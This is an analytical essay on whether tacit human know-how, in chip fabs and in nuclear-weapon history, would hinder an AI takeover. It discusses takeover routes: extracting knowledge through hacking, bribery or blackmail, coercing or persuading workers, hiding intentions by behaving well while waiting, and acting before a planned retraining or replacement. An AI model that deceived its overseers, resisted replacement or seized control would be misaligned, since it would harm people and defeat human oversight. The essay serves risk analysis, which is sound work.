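The physicist César Hidalgo, who studies how economies grow, calls the fourth limit a "personbyte". According to CFA Institute's review of his book *Why Information Grows*, this is the most knowledge and know-how that one person can process in practice. Anything that takes more than a personbyte to make needs a team. According to Physics World, Hidalgo extends the idea to companies with a "firmbyte", and Thought Economics quotes him as saying that the knowledge of people, teams and firms "grows and then saturates".

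Nobody has measured how many personbytes of knowledge it takes to make an advanced chip or how many an AI system can hold, but suppose the chip takes 10,000 and one system can hold 100. At least 10,000 people would have to cooperate to make the chip, and in practice more, because people who work together need to share some knowledge to understand one another. 100 AI systems could do the same job. The knowledge would still be distributed, but among far fewer holders, leaving fewer places for a misunderstanding to arise.

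Patel doubts that AI firms would do away with specialists. Facts take little space to store, and he notes that even a small language model stores more about both particle physics and leaking drains than a non-expert knows. Skills and tacit knowledge seem to take up many more weights, so he expects AI workers to share most facts but specialise in different skills. Alon thinks the shared facts would be useful on their own. Darwin arrived at natural selection after reading Malthus on population, and Google's founders ranked web pages much as scholars count citations. Alon thinks the published literature contains many more such connections, which people miss because nobody can read all of it.

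AI systems also have a short-term limit, because a language model can consider only so much text at once. The largest limits that *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) listed were about a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, that is about 83 hours of talk, or two working weeks for one employee. The workforce's ten years of talk would come to about 19 trillion tokens. To use it, a system would have to look up relevant passages as needed, or developers would have to train it on the transcripts. Developers already train language models on trillions of tokens, so training on the transcripts is more plausible than it may sound.

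Humans can still process much less information than AI can. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious, deliberate reasoning handles as few as 60 bits a second, so a human manager could not follow two people talking at once.

### Leaving and dying

A company staffed by humans loses some of its know-how whenever someone retires, and it keeps the rest only by teaching newcomers. An AI worker's weights last as long as someone keeps the file, and a firm that made the worker worse by retraining it could restore last year's version. The worker's knowledge can still go out of date. If it knew every quirk of a machine in 2025, it is less useful once the company has replaced that machine.

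AI may also disrupt the passing of tacit skills from one generation of workers to the next. The economist Enrique Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which young workers pick up these skills in their first jobs. AI lets senior workers do more by themselves, so there are fewer such jobs. In his model, competing firms automate more early-career work than is good for society. Ide makes no claim about catastrophe, but his result matters for the barrier view. If a factory's AI systems keep learning while its human staff stop passing on their skills, then after some decades the humans may be the ones who lack the know-how, and they could hardly protect themselves by withholding it.

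### Hayek's argument when local knowledge can travel

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens to Hayek's case for the "man on the spot" if AI can record his knowledge and send it elsewhere. They consider a headquarters and several local managers, such as the owner of a café franchise and the people who run the cafés. Each café's ovens and other equipment are useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood.

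No contract can cover every situation, so it matters who owns the ovens. A manager who owns them has more reason to study local tastes, because she could keep trading if she fell out with the franchise. If her knowledge cannot be recorded, the model supports giving her the ovens, much as Hayek would have advised. If AI can record it, headquarters can own both the ovens and the record, and coordinate all the cafés.

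Whether this pays depends mainly on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. The second, α, is the share of the uncoordinated value that she could obtain without headquarters, between 0 and 1. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can process the information from only *K*, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

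If α is one half and headquarters can keep track of only ten of 100 cafés, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 15 before central ownership is sure to win. If headquarters can keep track of all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough. Central ownership may also win with smaller factors.

This model includes human limits in two places. One is *K*, which AI raises by processing more information. The other is the assumption that the manager's knowledge cannot be separated from her. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, AI undermines this assumption by making existing records easier to search, extracting working habits from sensor data and transcripts, and finding patterns that no human knew. The model shows what follows if AI does all this, but it does not measure how much of a manager's knowledge AI can record.

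Their historical cases show that some of this knowledge could be recorded long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock. Hayek had used surplus stock as an example of knowledge that only the person on the spot would have. But selling biscuits is much simpler than making computer chips, and the two economists accept that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

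Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, thinks knowledge could just as well flow the other way, from headquarters to local owners. The people who handle marketing and supply chains at a franchise's headquarters hold much of its tacit knowledge, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. AI might let the owner of one restaurant forecast demand as well as a large chain does, and so operate without the chain.

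Goldfarb and the two economists he criticises agree that AI could make tacit knowledge easier to move. They disagree about who would gain power as a result, and each outcome could lead to a different kind of catastrophe. If know-how collects in one place, it would help whoever controls that place to take over, including an AI system that runs it. If know-how spreads, it would help small groups, and Goldfarb lists cyberattacks and advanced weapons among the risks of spreading AI's abilities widely.

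### Learning it the first time

The most serious weakness of the human-limits view is that copying can spread a skill only after an AI has learned it. A million copies of an AI worker that has never learned to etch a wafer are no better at etching than one. Patel's imagined company starts with workers that already have the skills of the best humans, so he explains how such skills would spread but says little about how an AI would first get them.

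An AI that learns from people is still constrained by its teachers' human limits. An engineer who cannot explain her skill to an apprentice cannot explain it to an AI either. The AI can watch her more closely than an apprentice would, combine her case with thousands of others and remember all of it. But if neither her words nor the sensor data contain the crucial detail, the AI will have to discover it by experiment. Experiments take time for reasons unrelated to human minds, such as the months a wafer can need to pass through a factory.

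A company may also be able to stop outsiders from copying its AI systems. Patel points out that General Motors could hire as many of Tesla's engineers as it liked and still not have Tesla's self-driving software, or the millions of hours of driving it learned from. If TSMC trained AI systems to run its factories, its know-how would likewise be in files that it could keep secret. The barrier would then depend on that secrecy. Unlike the skill of a workforce, the files could be taken in a single theft, and the thief could run as many copies as his computers could handle.

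The 28 terabytes would also go out of date because of the daily changes Hayek described. They would record the factory as it was when the employees spoke, and within weeks a supplier might have changed a chemical or a technician might have replaced a pump. An AI system could keep up if it received live data from the factory, but not if it had only a stolen copy. The basic methods would go out of date much more slowly than details such as the state of the pumps.

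Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that local decisions may work better in turbulent times, when quick reactions to local information are most valuable. They also note that machine learning tends to fail on rare cases because it has little data on them. A takeover that people resisted would produce both conditions, with interrupted supplies, missing staff and new faults. An AI already in charge of the factory could run copies of itself on site, but they too would have little experience to draw on.

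### Which kinds of tacit knowledge are left

Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge help to show how much of the barrier each side can claim.

The human-limits view is strongest for relational knowledge, which people could state but don't. An AI system could ask any number of questions without tiring and compare the answers of people who had never met. But some of this knowledge is secret, and an AI system's speed does not make people more willing to reveal it. Defenders of the barrier can argue that this part still offers protection for as long as it stays secret.

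The advantage in somatic knowledge, the skill of a trained body, is more evenly divided between people and machines. Once one robot has learned a movement, identical robots can copy it. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think people are still more dexterous, for example at folding laundry or buttoning a shirt. They expect such advantages to shrink, which would weaken any protection that depends on what robots cannot yet do.

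Collective knowledge is the hardest kind for the human-limits view to explain. Collins argues that a machine would have to become a member of a society to acquire it, however fast it processes information. If he is right, this part of the barrier has nothing to do with the limits of individual minds. Turner, however, would deny that collective knowledge exists.

Language models pose a problem for Collins's view. He counts the rules of ordinary speech as collective knowledge, yet the models follow those rules fluently after learning them largely from text. A defender of Collins could answer that the models get the rules from people who belong to a society, and would fall behind as the language changed if they received no new text. That may be true, but their fluency might still last long enough for a takeover. AI systems that work with people every day and learn from their corrections also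 take some part in social life, and it is unclear how much participation collective knowledge requires.

Chip-making probably depends less on collective knowledge than Ball's example suggests. An electrical test can show whether a chip works, without the communal judgment needed to decide whether a misshapen loaf is still acceptable. Factory staff rely on shared customs, such as whose warning to take seriously and when to stop the line, but AI systems running an entire factory could replace many of these with their own. Collective knowledge would matter more wherever an AI had to persuade people, because it would have to meet their standards.

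## The case that an AI could do without the know-how

The way-round view is that an AI could cause a catastrophe without holding the relevant tacit and distributed knowledge itself. People who take this view can grant Ball that TSMC's engineers know things no AI system will master for decades. They see three ways round the obstacle:

- obtain pieces of the knowledge from the people who hold it, as the need arises;
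- leave the knowledge with those people, and direct, pay or coerce them to use it;
- choose a catastrophe that does not require it.

An AI system could mix these, for example by paying most of a workforce and stealing what the rest would not sell.

### Obtaining the knowledge from its holders

People already give confidential material to AI systems without being asked. In 2023, Samsung restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT because staff in its semiconductor division had entered proprietary source code and internal meeting notes. In *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, Alon writes that they did so within three weeks of getting permission to use ChatGPT, and cites a 2026 survey in which 48% of employees admitted uploading sensitive company or customer information to chatbots. Uploading a single customer's address might count, so the figure is a poor measure of how much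 industrial know-how has leaked.

A chatbot learns what its users tell it only if the company that runs it stores the conversations and later trains a model on them, which contracts with business customers often forbid. An AI system acting against its developer's wishes would need some other way to read the stored conversations.

The Samsung material was in writing before it leaked, so the case is evidence about secrets, not tacit skill. Requests for help may reveal more. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot why a film is coming out uneven. The chatbot can't see the machine, so she has to describe what it did after its last cleaning, and when she tries a suggestion she reports whether it worked. In doing so, she puts into words facts she would never have written in a manual. Collins would call this relational knowledge, and a few thousand such conversations could contain a good deal of it,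 though they would still leave out the habits engineers never think to mention.

Companies may also deliberately teach AI systems their know-how. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, debated this with Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that developers would by then have trained AI systems on what Taiwanese chip workers know, because automating their work is profitable. Lee was unsure that it is. He said a factory would save thousands of salaries but doubted that it would run much faster without its staff.

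The shortage of chips supports Cotra on this point. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new fab takes two to three years to build, so the $52 billion to $56 billion TSMC plans to invest in 2026 will add almost nothing to that year's output. In the meantime, Wei is looking to raise productivity. TSMC therefore has good reason to let AI systems study its engineers, but equally good reason to keep those systems to itself.

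Most of the other methods on Alon's list are dishonest. They include hacking, bribery, blackmail, impersonation and setting up front companies in the supply chain. In 2026, AI agents entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission several times. Human thieves and spies have also stolen chip and atomic secrets. These methods work best on knowledge that is secret but written down. A bribed engineer can hand over only what she can put into words, unless she also agrees to do the work.

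### Leaving the knowledge with its holders

Ordinary trade lets people benefit from know-how they don't have. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips but owns no chip factory, so it pays TSMC to make them. An AI system that controlled a large company or a government could place orders in the same way, and TSMC's engineers would supply the know-how. This is close to Hayek's own solution to the problem of dispersed knowledge, because the buyer only has to offer a price.

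Being that buyer takes a lot of money. Alon gives the example of Truth Terminal, an AI agent that built up over a million dollars in cryptocurrency by promoting a token on social media. A million dollars would cover about ten minutes of TSMC's planned investment for 2026. An AI that started with nothing would be very far from commanding a chip industry, but one that already managed a big firm's purchasing would be spending the firm's money.

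Persuading people takes fewer resources, and AI systems are already good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with people ranging from laypeople to world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the final study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

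The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. A large volume of facts may sway a stranger's opinion, but it is less likely to persuade an engineer who knows far more about her factory than the AI does. Giving to a well-known charity is also a single small act that breaks no rules. The experiments do not measure whether an AI could get people to work against their employer or country for years.

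An AI might only need the engineers to keep making chips. The people it had to persuade would then be the managers and officials who might otherwise stop it, and most of them do not have the engineers' knowledge either.

AI systems could also give workers detailed instructions. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI might rapidly expand physical industry in three stages. In the first, human labourers become more productive by following AI direction. Fully autonomous robot factories come next, and then nanotechnology. Forethought, the research organisation that published the analysis, points out that many routes to takeover depend on AI control of new physical infrastructure, so a faster expansion could bring a takeover sooner.

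Cotra and Lee considered an extreme version, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee accepted that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way, a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything people can. He hoped people would refuse to put up with it.

How much an AI can avoid the need for know-how by directing human workers depends on how skilled they are. It can tell skilled workers what to make and leave the method to them. With unskilled workers it has to supply the method itself, so it must already have learned the skill from somebody. A middle course is for AI to train the workers. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* suggests that AI could do engineers' office work 100 to 1,000 times faster, which would leave chip factories short of technicians to repair and maintain the equipment, and that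 AI could then train many more technicians. This training might pass on tricks that experienced workers forget to mention, but trainees would still need practice to learn how tight a fitting should feel.

### How few people would have to cooperate

Cotra guesses that AI systems currently need tens of millions of people to keep them running. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain, from mines to power stations, and track the number as it falls. If the number reached thousands or hundreds, she thinks, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. Lee expects it to stay much higher, because many of the remaining jobs are in scattered places. If robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the rest.

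A similar argument applies to political power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and that AI could replace those people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise warns of a takeover by whichever humans control a superintelligence. A ruler with an army of machines would still need engineers who know how to make chips, but could concentrate on rewarding or threatening them instead of keeping soldiers and civil servants loyal.

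People disagree about whether threats would work. In *The Silicon Leash*, David Noel Ng argues that nobody can extract tacit knowledge from people who are not cooperating, and that even complete surveillance would miss the reasoning that leads an expert to feel that something is wrong with a production run. This is a good argument that the knowledge can't be extracted, but forced labour doesn't require extracting it, because the experts use it themselves on somebody else's orders. For example, the Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his staff designed the Tu-2 bomber while they were prisoners.

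Coercion may work less well in chip-making than in aircraft design, because small lapses compound over so many steps. Resentful engineers could ruin much of the output through carelessness alone, and an overseer who lacked their knowledge would have trouble telling sabotage from bad luck. A ruler would probably get better chips by paying the engineers well than by coercing them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any threats or coup. Companies and governments gradually hand over work and decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better. Governments and markets have served people partly because they needed people's labour and spending, and this incentive weakens as AI takes over. TSMC's know-how does not stop this process. Its engineers might keep bargaining power that other workers had lost, but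 they could use it to look after themselves.

### What each catastrophe requires

The table sets out what different catastrophes would need and who might supply it.

| Catastrophe | Knowledge it requires | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A small group carries out a mass-casualty biological attack | How to make and spread the agent | The group's members, with AI advice |
| A small group uses AI to seize a state | How to control the armed forces and the administration | Officials who join in, and AI systems in place of those who refuse |
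| An AI takes over and keeps people at work | How to persuade, pay or threaten people; chip-making continues as before | The existing workforce |
| People gradually lose control to AI systems | Whatever companies and governments already use | The companies and governments themselves |
| An AI kills everyone and survives | A way to kill everyone, and how to run mines, power stations, chip factories and repair shops | AI systems and robots that have already learned it |
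| An AI kills everyone and does not survive | A way to kill everyone | AI systems, perhaps with human helpers |

Only an AI that meant to outlive humanity would need to know how to make chips, or some substitute, without human help. It would also need the know-how of every industry that supplies the chip-makers, which is far more than Ball's example of TSMC suggests.

An AI might cause extinction without surviving it if its goal did not require it to last, if it was following orders from people who wanted everyone dead, or if it misjudged its ability to keep the power on. In these cases, the barrier view has to rely on the weapon being hard to build without know-how. Experts disagree about how much protection this gives for biological weapons.

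### The silicon leash

If an AI relies on human chip-makers, it has a reason not to harm them. Ng calls this dependence the "silicon leash" and estimates that it would last at least 10 to 20 years. The Dutch company ASML, which has more than 5,000 suppliers, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and spent 17 years developing the technology. A leading-edge fab costs $20 billion to $40 billion. Ng expects an AI that took control by force to lose the engineers' tacit knowledge and face sabotaged fabs and broken supply chains. He concludes that cooperation would be better for both sides.

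*The Silicon Leash* doesn't explain how it arrived at 10 to 20 years. ASML's 17 years are probably the closest thing to a basis, but ASML was developing a machine that nobody had built before, and an AI would have working examples to study. On the other hand, a lithography machine is only one part of the supply chain.

Other people's forecasts vary more widely. Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could make more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee put the chance that one would exist within 20 years at under 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

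Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee thinks today's humanoid robots lack the hands, stamina and durability of a human body, and that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots he thinks necessary. Cotra suspects the robots' minds hold them back more than their bodies do. She also thinks AI systems might skip robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology, in which case the engineers' knowledge of silicon would stop mattering.

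Cotra agrees with Ng that AI systems would destroy themselves too if they killed the last human before they were self-sufficient. But she thinks they could plausibly take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while still depending on people for important physical work. They might also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed.

Ng's own scenario gives another reason to doubt that the leash keeps chip-makers safe. He expects AI to put so many office workers out of a job that demand collapses and companies stop investing. By his figures, a fab becomes unsustainable below 50% to 60% of capacity, so some fabs would close and their know-how would begin to disappear. His dates and amounts are guesses, but many firms could cause this outcome by replacing their own staff, even if no AI system wanted it and however much the AI systems needed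 the fabs.

### How long the existing chips would last

An AI system would not stop working on the day the chip factories closed, because it could keep using the chips already in data centres. If a fraction *r* of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after *t* years is

share left = (1 − *r*)^*t*

At a failure rate of 9% a year, about 39% of the chips would still work after ten years.

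The 9% is Shilov's estimate for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI. It appears in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days. Shilov attributed 148 of them to the GPUs and another 72 to their memory. At that rate, there would be about 1,490 such interruptions a year, equal to 9% of the number of chips.

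This estimate counts every such interruption as a dead chip, although a fault can stop a training run without destroying the hardware. But it could also be too low, because Shilov thinks GPUs probably fail more often after their first year.

Two other estimates show how sensitive the result is. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a later Meta job that ran on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU or GPU-memory faults caused just under a third of these interruptions. With eight GPUs to a server, that comes to about 3.3% of GPUs a year. At the other extreme, Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* counts all 419 interruptions in the earlier run, which gives one failure per 50,000 hours of GPU use, or about 17.5% a year.

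| Chips lost each year | Basis | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | GPU and GPU-memory faults, from Salpekar and colleagues | 85% | 71% | 51% |
| 9% | GPU and GPU-memory faults, from Shilov | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 17.5% | All interruptions, from Epoch AI | 38% | 15% | 2% |

Shilov also reported a much shorter estimate from an unnamed Google architect, whose opinion was that heavily used GPUs last three years at most. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced this to an anonymous investor's post, which seemed to quote a paid interview. He pointed instead to Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, where over 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled position survived for three years. Titan's chips drew less power than today's, so they may have been under less strain.

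Even 39% could be a lot of computing power. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be down to about 39,000 after ten years, still more than twice as many as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. An AI could also make itself run on less computing power. If each copy needed 9% less every year, the number of copies would stay the same as chips failed. Cotra expects AI systems to find such savings at first but eventually run out of them.

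The chips would still depend on maintenance, because the drives, cables and cooling equipment in their servers break too. In the Llama 3 run, Meta's automated systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. Such systems can take a faulty server out of a job, but people still have to repair the server and keep the electricity flowing. Without people or capable robots, a data centre might shut down long before many of its chips had failed. An AI would therefore depend most urgently on power workers and repair technicians, whose skills are much more widespread than those of TSMC's engineers. Any one of these workers would be easier to replace, but the AI would have to control many more of them.

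### Extinction, loss of control or haste

The silicon leash gives an AI that wants to survive and understands what it depends on a strong reason not to kill everyone yet. It gives a weaker reason to keep everyone alive, because if AI systems need tens of millions of people, that is less than 1% of the world's population. Ng could reply that those workers rely on farmers, doctors, shippers and suppliers in dozens of countries, so the true number is far higher. He is probably right about today's economy, but nobody has worked out how small an economy could be and still make advanced chips.

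To prevent extinction, the need for human know-how would also have to deter every AI system capable of causing it, and everyone who gives such a system orders. A terrorist group with a pathogen, for example, would not be deterred by the prospect of TSMC having no staff in ten years.

An AI's dependence on human know-how gives people much less protection against losing control. Rulers have always depended on farmers without having to obey them. Chip-makers could turn their know-how into power only if they knew whom they were working for, agreed on what to demand and could stop work without ruining themselves. An AI that gave its orders through ordinary companies might keep them from knowing that they were working for it.

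States may have more leverage than the workers. Stratechery points out that Chinese missiles could destroy Taiwan's chip industry without an invasion, and argues that China would have good reason to do so if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage. A government could make the same threat against a rogue AI that needed new chips. The government would have to notice the takeover in time, still control its missiles, and accept losing the chips its own economy used. Chips already in data centres would keep working for years after the strike.

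Dependence on people mainly gives an AI a reason to wait. The delay would help people if they used it to find out what the AI was planning. But a patient AI would behave well in the meantime, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of its intentions. Cotra suggests watching for steps a misaligned AI takes to become more self-sufficient. Chip companies, power companies and robot makers will take many of the same steps for profit, so a misaligned AI's steps may not stand out.

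An AI might also be unable to wait. If it expects its developer to retrain or replace it next year, it cannot count on having ten years to automate the chip factories. It would then have to either give up or try to take over while it still needed people to run them.

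## How know-how has been copied, stolen and lost

States and companies have often tried to make something that others already knew how to make. Some had stolen documents, some hired people who had done it before, and one had only its own incomplete records. A nuclear weapon or a chip factory is also much closer to what Ball has in mind than the TEA laser, which fitted on a laboratory bench.

### Uninventing the bomb

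MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, contrary to the common view that the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. Designers rely on tacit knowledge as well as textbooks. If they stopped work and nobody learned from them, the textbooks would survive, but anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to do something closer to reinventing it than copying it. In the version of the article printed in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that a break of about two generations might be enough.

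Part of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. By the spring of 1943, physicists understood the idea of the bomb and most of the relevant physics. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, told a friend that designing it would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first staffing plan for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the unexpected work was engineering. For example, the physicists had assumed that the armed forces could supply a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another, but no existing gun was suitable, so the laboratory had to design its own.

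The two sociologists also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that computer simulations could not replace judgement, which people gained by working with experienced colleagues and seeing how tests turned out. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War.

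The designers had a motive for saying that judgement mattered, since if their skill depended on tests, that was an argument against banning them. But the minority who favoured a ban said so too, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

The spread of nuclear weapons fits the argument less well. By 1995, five states besides the United States had set off nuclear explosions, mostly with little or no help from experienced designers, and all their first tests seem to have worked. The first two tests by Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed in 1953 even though its staff could read what Los Alamos had written. Dennis treats this as a good example of missing tacit knowledge, but Livermore had deliberately chosen an untried design, so its failures are better evidence that doing something new is hard than that copying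 is hard.

### What the Soviet Union got from its spies

The Soviet bomb is the best test of how much know-how documents alone can transfer, because nobody worked in both the Soviet and American programmes. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans were about to test. The Soviet designers decided to copy it. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original, even though Stalin gave the work top priority.

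Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said that Fuchs's information did little to reduce the number of experiments. His team had to repeat the same calculations and tests. Khariton first asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. According to MacKenzie, most of the trouble was in engineering, such as casting large, uniform pieces of explosive and making the charges go off together. In 1948 the programme brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to lead this work.

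Estimates of the time espionage saved are fairly close. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts an interview in which the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov put it at one or two years at most. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. The historian David Holloway thinks the secrets saved "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). If the programme would otherwise have taken four and a half to six years, espionage shortened it by 11% to 33%.

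People who made these judgements sometimes had reputations to protect. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed that their information had made the Soviet bomb possible. The scientists who built it angrily published secret records to show how much they had done themselves, but they admitted that the stolen information had helped them avoid unproductive approaches.

Recovering tacit knowledge took up only part of the remaining four years, because the Soviet Union also had to build an atomic industry in a country devastated by war. The two sociologists acknowledge that nobody can tell how long the design would have taken if the plutonium had been available from the start. Some of the delay was therefore due to Ball's first obstacle, capital, and would have occurred even if Fuchs had somehow handed over everything known at Los Alamos.

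### When experienced people or ready-made material were available

Britain had much better help, because more than 20 of its scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their papers behind when the collaboration ended, but they wrote a manual from memory that was supposed to spare Britain from repeating the laboratory's work. Building a bomb still took Britain five years, from 1947 to 1952. The British could list the bomb's components but did not know how to make all of them. For instance, none of the scientists knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium. The knowledge was distributed across a large laboratory, and even 20 people spread through it had not seen everything.

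Tacit knowledge was again only part of the problem. Other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had less money than the United States. The designers also changed the American design because they thought it unsafe to take off with a fully assembled bomb.

Pakistan may be better evidence, because it reportedly had both a bomb design and the uranium to build it. American officials said that China gave Pakistan detailed plans for a bomb that China had already tested. Dennis also cites news reports that in 1982 China supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Pakistan still took several years to master the design. As one American official put it, having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". If the reports are true, a shortage of uranium cannot explain all of the delay. But the programme was secret, and most of what outsiders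 know about it comes from officials and newspapers.

From the mid-1970s, Iraq collected published research, computer programs and specialised machines from Western companies to build a nuclear bomb, but it still had none by the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors later found that a lack of skilled people had slowed uranium enrichment and weapon design. Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and foreign governments had intercepted some of the equipment Iraq had ordered.

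Iraq's failure is now 35 years old, though, and machines can reduce the need for skill. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine and learn to use it. Any estimate of how much tacit knowledge protects against a technology may therefore go out of date.

A less ambitious group might also need less skill. In the 1960s, Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing secret about nuclear weapons to design one from public sources. They succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, but they did not have to build it. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone who obtained the nuclear material could build a crude bomb with readily available equipment. Other experts disagreed, and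 Taylor later signed a more cautious analysis. Nobody is known to have tried to build such a bomb. The two sociologists could not rule out that it would work, and this concession is important because a terrorist group would not need the reliable arsenal that states were trying to build.

### Knowing that it could be done

A newcomer who sees somebody else succeed learns that the goal is worth the money. After the Americans used atomic bombs in 1945, the Soviet Union turned a modest research project into a national priority. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that a country didn't have to be a superpower to build a bomb. The Americans had also shown which methods worked, so later programmes could save money by pursuing one of them instead of several at once.

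The dates below come from MacKenzie. Years are approximate, especially for the start of the Chinese programme.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test | Years after first atomic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
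| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 1967 | 3 |

All four later countries took longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, even though they knew it was possible. Three of the four then moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. Doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb could work had slowed early American work on it, and later designers did not have those doubts. They also had weapons laboratories with experienced staff by then, so the table cannot show which advantage mattered more. The American time of three years is also not a fair benchmark for the atomic bomb, because few countries could match the resources the United States put into it during the war.

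### A material that nobody could make again

The United States has since lost some of its own know-how. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76. The United States had made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of the process. Nearly all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities.

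*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes what followed. The weapons agency wanted two years to practise in a new factory before full production, but the factory opened about a year late. In March 2007, staff found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The agency spent $69 million on the problem: $22 million to fix Fogbank production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

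The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposes nuclear weapons, objected that the auditors had found bad management, not a lack of expertise. A spokesman for the agency also denied that it had lost crucial skills, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*. The auditors did say the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, but they blamed the delay on its failure to carry out its own plan for relearning it. In 2000 the agency had dropped work on a substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

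Los Alamos later explained that the original Fogbank had depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials. The modern process removed it. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told an interviewer about it in retirement. As with the short leads on the TEA laser, people could reproduce the impurity by accident if they copied everything, but could easily lose it if they tried to improve on the original.

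### Copying a whole factory

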